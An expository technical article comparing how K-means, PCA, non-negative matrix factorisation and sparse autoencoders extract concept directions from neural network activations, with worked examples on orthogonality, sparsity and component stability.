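# Orthogonality and sparsity in extracting concept dictionaries from neural network activations

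## Activations, concepts and dictionaries

A concept dictionary is a set of directions in the internal space of a neural network. Researchers choose the directions so that they can rewrite what the network has computed for an input as a mixture of a few recognisable parts. In a network that classifies photographs, one direction might stand for fur and another for a car wheel. People extract these dictionaries to find out what a trained network relies on, and sometimes to change its behaviour by strengthening or weakening a concept. The main methods come from different areas of statistics and signal processing. They all solve the same approximation problem, but they place different constraints on the directions and on the amounts in which the directions combine.

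### What a layer puts out

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The units' outputs are the layer's activations. A layer with p units turns one input into a list of p numbers, which is a point in a space of p dimensions. Stacking the lists for n inputs gives the *activation matrix* A, with n rows and p columns.

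What counts as a row depends on the network. In a language model, a row usually corresponds to one token (a word or part of a word). A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of an image, so a layer's output for one image is a grid with a list of numbers at each position. One can average over the grid to get one row per image, or keep each position as a separate row. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) uses one row per position, which makes it possible to show where in the image a concept appears. In ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the last grid has 7 × 7 positions with 2,048 numbers each, so 100 images give 4,900 rows.

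Many image classifiers use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as their nonlinear function. It keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Weighted sums of 2.1, −0.7 and 0.4 become activations of 2.1, 0 and 0.4. After a ReLU, A therefore contains no negative numbers. Other layers can have negative activations. For example, the residual stream of a language model, a running total to which every layer adds its output, contains both positive and negative numbers.

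### Why a direction and not a unit

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) cast doubt on the obvious method of reading A column by column, naming each unit after what its most strongly activating images share. They compared the images that most strongly activate a single unit with those whose activations have the largest inner product with a random direction, that is, a random weighted combination of all the units. The two sets looked equally coherent, on both handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs. They concluded that the space as a whole carries the meaning, and that the units are not a privileged way of dividing it.

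That conclusion was somewhat too strong. Szegedy and colleagues judged only the top few images for each direction, and by eye. Network Dissection instead matches units against labelled visual concepts and counts the matches. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that rotating the axes of a layer significantly lowers the number of distinct concepts that align with single units, so units match concepts better than random directions do. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives a plausible reason. In a purely linear network, any set of axes would serve equally well, but a function such as ReLU acts on each unit separately, which may encourage features to align with the units.

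Single units match concepts better than random directions do, but they are not necessarily the best directions available. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared the best single filter for a concept with a learned weighted combination of all the filters in the layer, using images with human labels for more than a thousand concepts. On average, the combinations were better both at outlining the concept in the image and at detecting its presence. Even for plain colours, they outperformed single filters by up to four times. For most categories, detection accuracy kept improving up to around 50 filters, and many filters served several unrelated concepts. Fong and Vedaldi also argue that at least some concepts must share channels, because a layer usually has far fewer channels than there are things to recognise in a complex scene.

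*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) made it standard to treat language models' representations as composed of features that correspond to directions. In *superposition*, a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions.

Work from 2026 has partly revived the case for analysing networks through their individual units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of components that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 units sufficed, as few as with learned dictionaries, provided they measured the units immediately after the nonlinear function and not after the next matrix multiplication. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 published transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained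 to imitate what a layer computes. In late layers, features that closely match a single unit accounted for a large share of all feature activity, often more than half. For a sample of 1,500 two-word phrases, however, the best dictionary feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, and the best unit in almost none.

A unit is itself a direction, with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, so a method that searches all directions can still return units where they are the right answer. None of this is therefore a reason to avoid searching for directions, but it does mean that a good dictionary may contain many units.

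### Concept activation vectors, with labels and without

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the usual name for a concept's direction, the *concept activation vector* (CAV), and a method for finding it. To find the CAV for "striped", an analyst collects pictures of striped things (30 from a search engine can be enough) and random pictures, runs both sets through the network up to the chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

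The companion test, TCAV, measures whether the network uses the concept. For each image of a class such as zebra, it computes whether moving the activation slightly along the CAV raises the class score. The TCAV score is the fraction of images for which it does. Since any two sets of pictures yield some vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from one half. They also found that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often give CAVs that are "far from orthogonal". They regarded this as natural, which seems reasonable.

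The recipe depends on somebody thinking of the concept first. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, removed that step with a method they called ACE. It works on one class at a time:

1. Take about 50 images of the class and cut each into segments at three resolutions, to catch textures, parts and whole objects.
2. Resize every segment to the network's input size and record its activations at a late layer.
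3. Group the activations with K-means, an algorithm that places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats.
4. Discard segments far from their centre, and pass each remaining group to TCAV as the examples of one concept.

Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to spot the odd one out among six image segments. Participants succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's groups and 97% with concepts that humans had labelled. The classifier sometimes relied on questionable cues. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball.

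A segment in ACE belongs to one group or to none, so a patch showing both fur and grass cannot count as both. Zhang and colleagues also objected that because ACE discards segments and cannot map groups back to activations, nobody can calculate how much of the network's information the explanation has lost. They replaced the clustering with matrix factorisation, in a framework called ICE, to make that mapping possible.

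### One problem, four sets of constraints

That change exposed a common structure, which Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, wrote down in general form. All these methods look for two matrices U and V such that

A ≈ UVᵀ, with the squared error ‖A − UVᵀ‖² as small as possible.

The squared error is the sum of the squared differences over all entries of A. V is the *dictionary*. Each of its k columns is an *atom*, a vector of length p that represents one concept direction. Each row of U is the *code* for one activation, which gives the k strengths with which the atoms combine to rebuild it. For example, a layer with three units might have the atoms (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The code (3, 1) then means three times the first atom plus one times the second, which gives (6, 1, 4). If the true activation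 was (6, 1, 5), the squared error is 1.

An atom differs slightly in purpose from the CAV of Kim and colleagues, which separates activations that have a concept from those that lack it. An atom is added to other atoms to reconstruct an activation. The later literature uses "concept activation vector" for both.

A small error is not enough to determine the dictionary. The same point (6, 1, 4) is also three times (2, 1, 2) minus twice (0, 1, 1). The two pairs of atoms span the same plane, so they fit any data equally well. Infinitely many other pairs do too, so we need constraints to choose among them. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, argue that extraction methods need guarantees of *identifiability*, meaning that only one dictionary fits the data under the stated constraints, up to the order and scale of its atoms.

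Fel and colleagues place four families in this scheme: K-means, principal component analysis (PCA), non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

| Method | Constraint | Consequence for one activation |
|---|---|---|
| K-means (ACE) | Each row of U has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | One atom, at strength 1, stands in for the whole activation |
| PCA | VᵀV = I: atoms have length 1 and are at right angles | All atoms usually take part, with strengths of either sign |
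| NMF | U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0 | Atoms can only add, never cancel |
| SAE | A small network computes U from A; few entries per row are non-zero | A few atoms take part, out of a large stock |

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a code in which most strengths are exactly zero. Its dictionary is usually *overcomplete*, with more atoms than the layer has dimensions. In the TopK version, an encoder matrix turns the activation into one score per atom, and the autoencoder keeps the K largest scores and sets the others to zero. A decoder matrix, whose columns are the atoms, turns the remaining scores back into an activation. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the squared error between the rebuilt activation and the original. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million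 atoms on activations from GPT-4.

### Where ICE belongs

Some later papers mislabel ICE as only a PCA method. Fel and colleagues cite ICE under both PCA and NMF in their formula, which is defensible because Zhang and colleagues tried both. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shortens this to "ICE - PCA" and assigns NMF to CRAFT, a 2023 method that factorises the activations of image crops. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) uses the same label, and *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) also gives ICE the orthogonality constraint.

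This description of ICE is wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested clustering, PCA and NMF within one framework and recommended NMF, based on both computational experiments and experiments with human participants. Their title includes the word "non-negative". *FACE* (2025), a later extraction method, correctly describes ICE as an NMF method. A reader who trusts the wrong description will take ICE's results with human participants as support for orthogonal concepts, although PCA was one of the baselines that NMF was meant to outperform.

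### Four properties that are easy to confuse

The constraints in the table involve four separate properties, and having one of them rarely implies another.

- **Orthogonal atoms.** The inner product of any two atoms is zero. The atoms (1, 1) and (1, −1) qualify, although one of them contains a negative number.
- **Non-negative atoms.** No atom contains a negative number. The atoms (1, 0) and (1, 1) qualify, although the angle between them is only 45 degrees.
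- **Non-negative codes.** No strength is negative, so nothing gets subtracted. The code (1, 2, 1, 3) qualifies, and every atom in it is active.
- **Sparse codes.** Most strengths are exactly zero. The code (0, −3, 0, 0) qualifies, with a negative strength.

PCA requires orthogonal atoms but imposes none of the other properties. NMF requires both atoms and codes to be non-negative. Its codes also tend to be moderately sparse, though the constraint doesn't require this. K-means codes are non-negative and as sparse as possible, and its atoms are non-negative when the data is, because they are averages of data points. A TopK autoencoder imposes sparse codes. Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU to guarantee that the codes are non-negative, though they found it made no visible difference to training because the largest scores are almost always positive anyway. An autoencoder's atoms can have positive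 or negative entries and can be at any angle to one another. They cannot all be orthogonal if the dictionary is overcomplete, because a p-dimensional space has at most p mutually orthogonal directions.

Researchers often treat these properties as signs that a dictionary is interpretable. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, object that a dictionary can be overcomplete, nearly orthogonal and sparse in its codes without its atoms meaning anything to a person. In their view these conditions are at most necessary. Researchers therefore need a reason beyond neatness to impose a constraint. The question is which of the four properties a method should impose on a given layer, and how much each one increases reconstruction error, reduces the number of concepts people can recognise, and makes dictionaries less consistent between runs.

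## What orthogonality means and what PCA finds

PCA is the only one of the four methods that strictly requires orthogonal atoms. Anyone can check from the atoms alone, without seeing any data, whether their inner products are zero. Orthogonality is easy to confuse with two properties of the codes, which do depend on the data:

- **Uncorrelated codes.** The strengths of two atoms have zero covariance across the rows, so neither tends to rise or fall in a straight line with the other.
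- **Independent codes.** The strength of one atom gives no information of any kind about the strength of the other.

Orthogonal atoms can have correlated codes. If the activations are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) and the atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two strengths are always equal. Non-orthogonal atoms such as (1, 0) and (1, 1) can have independent strengths, for example if separate coin tosses set them. PCA guarantees orthogonal atoms and uncorrelated codes, but not independent codes.

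### PCA step by step

PCA goes back to a 1901 paper by Karl Pearson. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) derives it both as the flat subspace closest to the data points and as the projection that keeps the most variance, and shows that the two are equivalent.

1. **Centre.** The mean is (2, 2). Subtracting it leaves (3, −2), (−2, 3) and (−1, −1).
2. **Form the covariance matrix.** Multiply the centred entries together, add up over the rows and divide by n − 1, which is 2 here. Each unit has variance (9 + 4 + 1)/2 = 7, and their covariance is (−6 − 6 + 1)/2 = −5.5.
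3. **Take the eigenvectors.** An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. For a covariance matrix, the eigenvalue equals the variance of the data along that direction. Here the eigenvectors are (1, −1)/√2, with variance 12.5, and (1, 1)/√2, with variance 1.5. The k eigenvectors with the largest variances become the atoms.
4. **Project.** Each strength is the inner product of a centred activation with an atom. The three codes are (3.54, 0.71), (−3.54, 0.71) and (0, −1.41).

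PCA rebuilds an activation by adding the weighted atoms to the mean. Centring removes any feature that every row has at the same strength, so no atom can represent it.

The codes in the example are uncorrelated, since 3.54 × 0.71 − 3.54 × 0.71 + 0 = 0. PCA always produces uncorrelated codes. If Σ is the covariance matrix and vᵢ and vⱼ are two of its eigenvectors, the covariance of their strengths is vᵢᵀΣvⱼ = λⱼvᵢᵀvⱼ, where λⱼ is the eigenvalue of vⱼ. This is zero because the atoms are orthogonal. But the codes are not independent, since the second strength is −1.41 when the first is 0, and 0.71 otherwise.

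Most PCA software applies the *singular value decomposition* (SVD) directly to the centred activations instead of computing the covariance matrix. The SVD factors any matrix as LSVᵀ, where the columns of L and of V are orthogonal with length 1, and S is a diagonal matrix of non-negative singular values. The columns of V are the atoms, LS is the code, and each squared singular value divided by n − 1 is a variance. Avoiding the covariance matrix reduces rounding error. A ratio of 10⁸ between two singular values becomes 10¹⁶ between the variances, and at that point a computer rounds the smaller variance to zero.

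### What orthogonality buys

The first benefit is that each strength can be computed separately, with one inner product. This doesn't work when the atoms aren't orthogonal. The activation (6, 1, 4) from the previous section is three times the atom (2, 0, 1) plus once the atom (0, 1, 1). Projecting it onto each atom separately gives strengths of 3.2 and 2.5 instead of 3 and 1, because each projection also picks up part of the other atom. Getting the correct strengths requires solving for both together.

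Orthogonality also makes the components' variances add up to the total variance of the units. In the example, the components' variances of 12.5 and 1.5 sum to 14, as do the two units' variances of 7 and 7. The first component therefore accounts for 89% of the variance. Analysts often plot these shares in order and keep only the components before a sharp drop. That drop can be hard to find, and *Mathematics of Data Science* shows a poorly defined one even for a standard collection of handwritten digits.

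The best-known benefit is reconstruction. According to the Eckart–Young theorem, no dictionary with k atoms can rebuild the centred activations with a smaller squared error than the first k principal components. Call the centred matrix A, with singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, and let B be any reconstruction from k atoms, with singular values b₁ ≥ b₂ ≥ …. The proof uses an inequality due to von Neumann, which gives

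‖A − B‖² ≥ (s₁ − b₁)² + (s₂ − b₂)² + …

A product of k atoms and their codes has at most k non-zero singular values. Even if B matches the first k exactly, an error of s²ₖ₊₁ + s²ₖ₊₂ + … remains, and PCA achieves this minimum. With one atom, PCA reconstructs the example's activations as (4.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 4.5) and (2, 2), with a squared error of 3 out of a total squared deviation from the mean of 28.

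This advantage comes from the choice of subspace, not from orthogonality. Every subspace has an orthogonal basis, so requiring orthogonal atoms does not increase the reconstruction error, and any other k atoms that span the same subspace do equally well. The theorem identifies a subspace but does not determine which directions in it should be treated as concepts.

It also counts all the atoms in the dictionary, including those that are inactive for a given input. *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks* (Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla, 2025) describes PCA as an upper bound on the variance that any linear decomposition can explain, but this is true only for decompositions with the same total number of atoms. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) tested different totals on AlphaEarth embeddings, which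 describe each 10-metre square of land with 64 numbers. The first 16 principal components explained 70% of the variance. Sparse autoencoders with 1,024 atoms, of which about 16 were active per square, explained 97.3%. Even 1,024 random, untrained atoms explained 78%, because the autoencoder could use a different 16 for each square.

Orthogonality lets us change one coordinate without changing the others. Moving an activation by an amount t along atom vᵢ changes its projection onto vⱼ by t × vᵢᵀvⱼ, which is zero for orthogonal atoms. For non-orthogonal atoms of length 1, the change is t times their cosine. *From Stories to Features* (2026) extracted 1,036 concept vectors from language models. In Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth versus coldness has a cosine of 0.943 with the one for empathy versus indifference, so moving an activation one unit towards warmth also moves it 0.943 units towards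 empathy. Orthogonality would prevent this overlap at the edited layer, although later layers could still mix the two concepts.

### What it costs

One drawback of orthogonality is that a dictionary can have no more atoms than the layer has units. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) derives this limit from the fact that mutually orthogonal vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. The limit rarely matters for one image class, where analysts extract far fewer concepts than there are units. But Fel and colleagues point out that the dictionaries of all classes combined typically have more atoms than the layer has units. Some later methods penalise overlap between atoms instead of forbidding it.

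PCA codes are also dense. In the example, (5, 0) and (0, 5) each have one non-zero entry, but their PCA codes have two. The first atom, (1, −1)/√2, stands for the first unit when its strength is positive and for the second unit when the strength is negative. If the two units detect fur and wheels, the atom represents a contrast between them, which is hard to name as a single concept.

Benson and colleagues measured this mixing by comparing components with maps of 20 groups of land-cover concepts, such as water and cropland. They counted a component as aligned with a group if its strength distinguished at least one of the group's classes from other land moderately well. The median PCA component aligned with 9 groups, compared with 12 for the original dimensions, so rotating the axes helped only a little. Most features of a sparse autoencoder aligned with one group or none. But an autoencoder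 with random atoms scored equally well, so the improvement came from sparsity and is weak evidence of the quality of the directions.

PCA can also produce reconstructions that the layer could never output. The one-atom reconstruction of (5, 0) was (4.5, −0.5), and no ReLU can output −0.5. Fel and colleagues list this among PCA's drawbacks. It matters when someone feeds the reconstruction back into the network to check whether the prediction stays the same, because the later layers never received such values in training.

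PCA also cannot make use of any tendency of concepts to line up with individual units, because it does not treat the units' axes differently from any other directions. Marvi and colleagues built artificial data from sparse parts and extracted components with PCA and NMF before and after rotating the data's axes. Once they had corrected for the rotation, the PCA components were unchanged, while the NMF components differed.

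### Why single components are unstable

Analysts estimate the covariance matrix from a sample, so it always contains some error. How far this turns the components depends on how different their variances are. Suppose that the true variances along two axes are 1.02 and 1.00 and their true covariance is 0, but the sample gives a covariance of 0.01. An error of this size is typical for 10,000 independent rows with a bell-shaped distribution. The angle θ by which the components turn satisfies

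tan 2θ = 2 × 0.01 / (1.02 − 1.00) = 1,

so θ is 22.5 degrees. With variances of 2 and 1, the same error gives tan 2θ = 0.02, a turn of about 0.6 degrees. If the two variances are equal, every pair of orthogonal axes in the plane is an equally valid answer, and sampling noise alone decides which one PCA returns.

The Davis–Kahan theorem covers the general case. In the version by Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, the sine of the angle between a true component and its estimate is at most

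2 × (size of the covariance error) / (gap to the nearest other variance),

where the size of the error is the most by which the error matrix can stretch a vector of length 1. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) interprets the error as noise and the gap as the strength of the signal. For variances of 2 and 1, the bound is 0.02, or about 1.1 degrees. For 1.02 and 1.00 it is 1, which permits any angle at all.

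The plane spanned by the two components is much more stable than the components themselves. Yu and colleagues also bound the error for a block of neighbouring components, where the only gaps that matter are those between the block's variances and the remaining ones. If a third direction has variance 0.1, the gap below the block is 0.9, and an error of size 0.01 tilts the plane of the first two components by less than 2 degrees, however much the axes turn within it. PCA on two samples can therefore find nearly the same subspace but give components that look unrelated. This may be part of the reason why Fel and colleagues found PCA the least stable of the three methods they compared.

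Small samples can also make noise look like structure. *Mathematics of Data Science* considers 1,000 rows of pure noise from 500 units, with a true variance of 1 in every direction. The estimated variances ranged from about 0.09 to 2.9. When one direction had a true variance of 2.5, it stood out from the rest, but when its true variance was 1.5, the estimated variances looked the same as for pure noise.

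### Are concepts orthogonal in the network?

Any test of this needs a baseline, because two random directions in a space of d dimensions are already nearly orthogonal. Their cosine is typically around 1/√d, or 0.022 for 2,048 dimensions.

Some of the evidence for orthogonality fails this comparison. Park and colleagues found that concepts that can vary separately, such as a word's gender and its language, have orthogonal directions under a "causal" inner product, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. This inner product corrects for correlations between the model's output vectors by first *whitening* them, which means rescaling the space so that the vectors have equal variance in all directions. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) justifies the correction on the grounds that correlations in the data can distort ordinary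 angles. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that, after whitening, joy and sadness also look orthogonal, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Made-up categories of unrelated objects also look orthogonal, as do concepts in a random, untrained output matrix. This seems a decisive objection to treating those angles as evidence of something the model has learned.

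*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves an orthogonality result for separated concepts under idealised conditions, but Lee and colleagues note that such analyses apply only to a model's last layer.

The best positive evidence comes from image models. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked what a network needs to recognise familiar concepts in new combinations. Suppose linear classifiers for colour and for shape must work on every combination, and must give the same probabilities whichever permitted subset of combinations they were trained on. Changing an object's colour then cannot affect its shape score. In the proof, each classifier's weights are parallel to the shift in the embedding when its concept changes, so the shifts for colour and for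 shape must be orthogonal. The result does not constrain how two colours, such as red and blue, are represented relative to each other.

Uselis and colleagues found that the shifts of different concepts had an average similarity of about 0.09 to 0.12 in pretrained image encoders, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Within a single concept, the average was about 0.54. Training therefore seems to push different concepts towards orthogonality. However, the theorem assumes perfect stability, which real models only approximate. Attributes such as colour and position can also vary freely, whereas the concepts in a dictionary for one class, such as a dog's ears and fur, usually appear together.

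Related concepts are often far from orthogonal. In *From Stories to Features*, warmth had cosines above 0.85 with its nearest neighbours. Its median cosine with the other 1,035 concepts was 0.163, about ten times the chance level for a model of that width.

PCA reliably recovers a set of concepts only if their directions are orthogonal, their strengths are uncorrelated and their variances are clearly different. Suppose that two concepts have directions of length 1 with cosine c, and independent strengths with variance 1. PCA returns the sum of the two directions, with variance 1 + c, and their difference, with variance 1 − c. At the cosine of 0.943 between warmth and empathy, the first component would be a blend of both and would account for 97% of the variance. If the concepts were orthogonal, the two variances would be equal and PCA's choice of axes would be arbitrary. Compressing a layer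 or comparing the subspaces that two samples occupy requires none of these three conditions, because the Eckart–Young theorem holds whichever way the concepts point.

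## What non-negativity and sparsity mean and what NMF finds

PCA blends overlapping concepts because its atoms must be orthogonal and its strengths can be negative. NMF drops the orthogonality requirement and forbids negative numbers altogether. It looks for the U and V that

minimise ‖A − UVᵀ‖² subject to U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0,

where the inequalities apply to every entry. Solutions tend to contain zeros, but nothing in this definition requires them.

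NMF can fit activations closely only if they are non-negative, as they are after a ReLU. A variant called semi-NMF accepts negative activations. NMF omits PCA's centring step because subtracting the mean would create negative entries.

### Solving for one matrix at a time

No formula gives the best U and V together. But if one of them is fixed, finding the other is a convex problem, which means that any local minimum is also the best solution. Gillis (2014), in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, explains that almost all NMF algorithms exploit this by alternating between the two. The most direct version is alternating non-negative least squares:

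1. Choose the number of atoms k, and fill U and V with random non-negative numbers.
2. Hold V fixed and find the best non-negative U. This splits into a separate problem for each activation, with only k unknown strengths.
3. Hold U fixed and find the best non-negative V. This splits into a separate problem for each unit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

In step 2, suppose the atoms are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and the activation is (4, 0, 1). Without a sign constraint, the best strengths are 1.89 and −0.44. The first atom contributes too much to the third unit, so a negative amount of the second atom cancels part of the excess. If strengths can't be negative, the best ones are 1.8 and 0, and the squared error rises from 0.44 to 0.80.

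Replacing −0.44 with zero removes some cancellation, so the first strength must also fall from 1.89 to 1.8 to compensate. Some algorithms save computation by skipping this correction and only setting negative strengths to zero. In a comparison of algorithms, Gillis warns that these usually fail to converge. The best results in that comparison came from a method that updates one atom, or one atom's strengths, at a time.

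### Why strengths are exactly zero

Let u be one strength in a finished solution, and let g be the rate at which the squared error changes as u increases. The solution must satisfy

u ≥ 0, g ≥ 0 and u × g = 0.

The last condition means that u or g is zero. If u is positive, the error must be flat, since otherwise a small change in u would reduce it. If u is zero, the error may still rise as u increases. In the example, g is 1.6 for the second atom, so adding any of it would worsen the fit. The constraint rules out subtracting it, so its strength stays at exactly zero. The same conditions hold for every entry of the atoms, so atoms contain exact zeros too.

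These conditions make zeros likely but don't guarantee them. A solution without zeros would need g = 0 everywhere, which is the condition for a factorisation with no sign constraint. This can happen when fitting the data requires no cancellation. In *An Exterior Method for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Lu, Monsoor and colleagues (2026) found that for a dense artificial dataset and some audio recordings, rotating the SVD solution was enough to make all its entries non-negative. In such cases the constraint doesn't increase the error and may not produce zeros.

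### Measuring sparsity

Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, describes the sparsity of NMF as "somewhat of a side-effect", which users cannot control. To control it, Hoyer defined an index for a list x of n numbers:

sparseness(x) = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √Σxᵢ²) / (√n − 1).

The index is 1 if only one number is non-zero, and 0 if all the numbers have the same size. For (1, 1, 0, 0) it is 0.59. Multiplying the whole list by a constant doesn't change the index, which is useful because NMF doesn't determine the scale of each atom. Doubling an atom and halving its strengths gives the same reconstruction.

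However, the index doesn't count zeros. The list (10, 1, 1, 1) has none, yet it scores 0.72, more than (1, 1, 0, 0). *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) similarly notes that the index arguably measures skewness rather than sparsity. A high score shows that a few strengths dominate, but the others may still be nonzero.

Marvi and colleagues applied the index to NMF of both brain scans and activations from image networks. The index was close to zero for ordinary NMF and clearly higher for a Bayesian version, which assumes from the start that small strengths and weights are more probable than large ones. This is good evidence that NMF does not reliably give sparse codes, even on network activations.

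### Parts and wholes

The usual argument for NMF is that it finds parts. Lee and Seung (2001), whose earlier work on photographs of faces made the method popular, contrast it with PCA, where atoms spread over the whole input and cancel one another. PCA can start with an average face and subtract a nose that doesn't match, but an NMF atom can't remove a nose that another atom has added.

If NMF rebuilds an activation exactly and one unit's activation is zero, the contributions to that unit must add up to zero. None of them is negative, so each must be zero. Every atom used in the reconstruction must therefore be zero at that unit. An atom that helps to rebuild many different activations can only contain units that are active in all of them, so it has few units. The zeros in the data push NMF towards parts, and this argument is weaker when there are few of them.

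When applied to faces, NMF sometimes finds parts and sometimes whole faces. With 49 atoms, it finds eyes, noses, moustaches and lips in 2,429 small, carefully aligned photographs. Hoyer reproduced this result, but the atoms were whole faces on a second collection, where the faces were less well aligned. *On the Equivalence of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization and K-means* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2008) also reports atoms that look like whole faces, and atoms that look like whole digits when the data are handwritten digits.

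Hoyer then fixed the sparseness index in advance. On the second collection, raising the atoms' index changed them from whole faces to parts. On the first, making the atoms sparse also gave parts, but requiring each atom to be active in few photographs, without constraining the atoms' own sparseness, gave whole faces. An atom that can appear in only a few photographs has to account for more of each one. Sparse atoms and sparse codes can therefore have opposite effects, so "sparse NMF" is ambiguous unless it is clear which matrix is sparse.

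Parts are not always what an analyst wants. On small patches of natural scenes, ordinary NMF gave round blobs. When Hoyer required the codes, but not the atoms, to be sparse, NMF gave edges and lines at different angles, which are generally considered better building blocks for images.

### Atoms as the edges of a cone

NMF also has a geometric description, which Donoho and Stodden give in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* The points that a set of atoms can produce with non-negative strengths form a cone with its tip at zero, and the atoms are its edges. With two units, the cone is a wedge, and the atoms are the two rays that bound it.

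An exact NMF is a cone with k edges. The cone contains every activation, because the codes are non-negative, and it lies within the region where all coordinates are non-negative, because the atoms are non-negative. If there is room between the data and the boundary of that region, several cones may fit, each giving a different dictionary with zero error.

### One pair of concepts under every constraint

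Suppose a layer has two units, and two concepts have directions of length 1 at angles of 0 and 60 degrees, which are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87). Each of two samples contains a different concept at strength 1, so the samples' activations are the same as the concept directions.

PCA without centring returns the normalised sum of the two concepts, (0.87, 0.5), and their normalised difference, (0.5, −0.87). The codes for the two samples are (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Neither atom is a concept, both samples use both atoms, and the second atom has a negative entry.

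For NMF, the wedge must contain both samples and stay between 0 and 90 degrees. One atom therefore has to be at 0 degrees, which is correct. The other can be anywhere from 60 to 90 degrees. If it has length 1 and is at an angle θ, the strengths for the second sample are sin(θ − 60°)/sin θ on the first atom and sin 60°/sin θ on the second. Neither is negative in this range, and the reconstruction is always exact:

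| Angle of second atom | Code of second sample | Sum of strengths | Hoyer index of that code | Hoyer index of second atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° (the true concept) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 75° | (0.27, 0.90) | 1.16 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| 90° | (0.50, 0.87) | 1.37 | 0.12 | 1 |

Non-negativity alone does not determine which of these rows is correct. Also requiring the atoms to be orthogonal gives 90 degrees, which is wrong. Two non-negative atoms can be orthogonal only if they have no unit in common, because their inner product is a sum of non-negative terms. The dictionary therefore consists of the two units themselves, and the second concept becomes a mixture. Requiring the sparsest atoms also gives 90 degrees.

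Minimising the sum of the strengths, with atoms of length 1, selects 60 degrees. Without the fixed length, longer atoms could make the sum arbitrarily small. The method works because, by the triangle inequality, a combination of vectors of length 1 can't be longer than the sum of their strengths. A sample of length 1 therefore needs strengths that sum to at least 1, and the sum is exactly 1 only if a single atom points in the same direction as the sample.

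The same argument works if negative strengths are allowed and one adds up their absolute values. In this example, sparsity finds the concepts without any help from non-negativity, while non-negativity without sparsity leaves a range of 30 degrees. Gordon, Levi and Gilboa (2026), in *SCoCCA*, impose sparsity on its own in this way. Their method extracts a dictionary from paired image and text embeddings, and then chooses each code w for an embedding x by minimising

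½‖Cw − x‖² + λΣ|wᵢ|,

where C is the dictionary and λ sets how heavily to penalise the strengths. The algorithm repeatedly moves all the strengths towards zero by a fixed amount and sets those that would cross zero to exactly zero. Strengths of either sign can survive.

Sparsity succeeds here because each sample shows only one concept. The same two activations could have come from concepts at 0 and 90 degrees, with the second sample showing both. In that case 90 degrees would be correct, and minimising the strengths would return a blend of the two concepts. The activations alone can't be used to tell which case holds, so imposing sparse codes means assuming that each sample shows few concepts.

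### Orthogonal codes and K-means

Requiring the codes to be orthogonal has a very different effect from requiring the atoms to be orthogonal. Each column of U contains one atom's strengths across all the samples. If two columns are non-negative and their inner product is zero, no sample can use both atoms. If this holds for every pair of columns, each sample uses at most one atom, as in clustering. In the example, this requirement selects 60 degrees.

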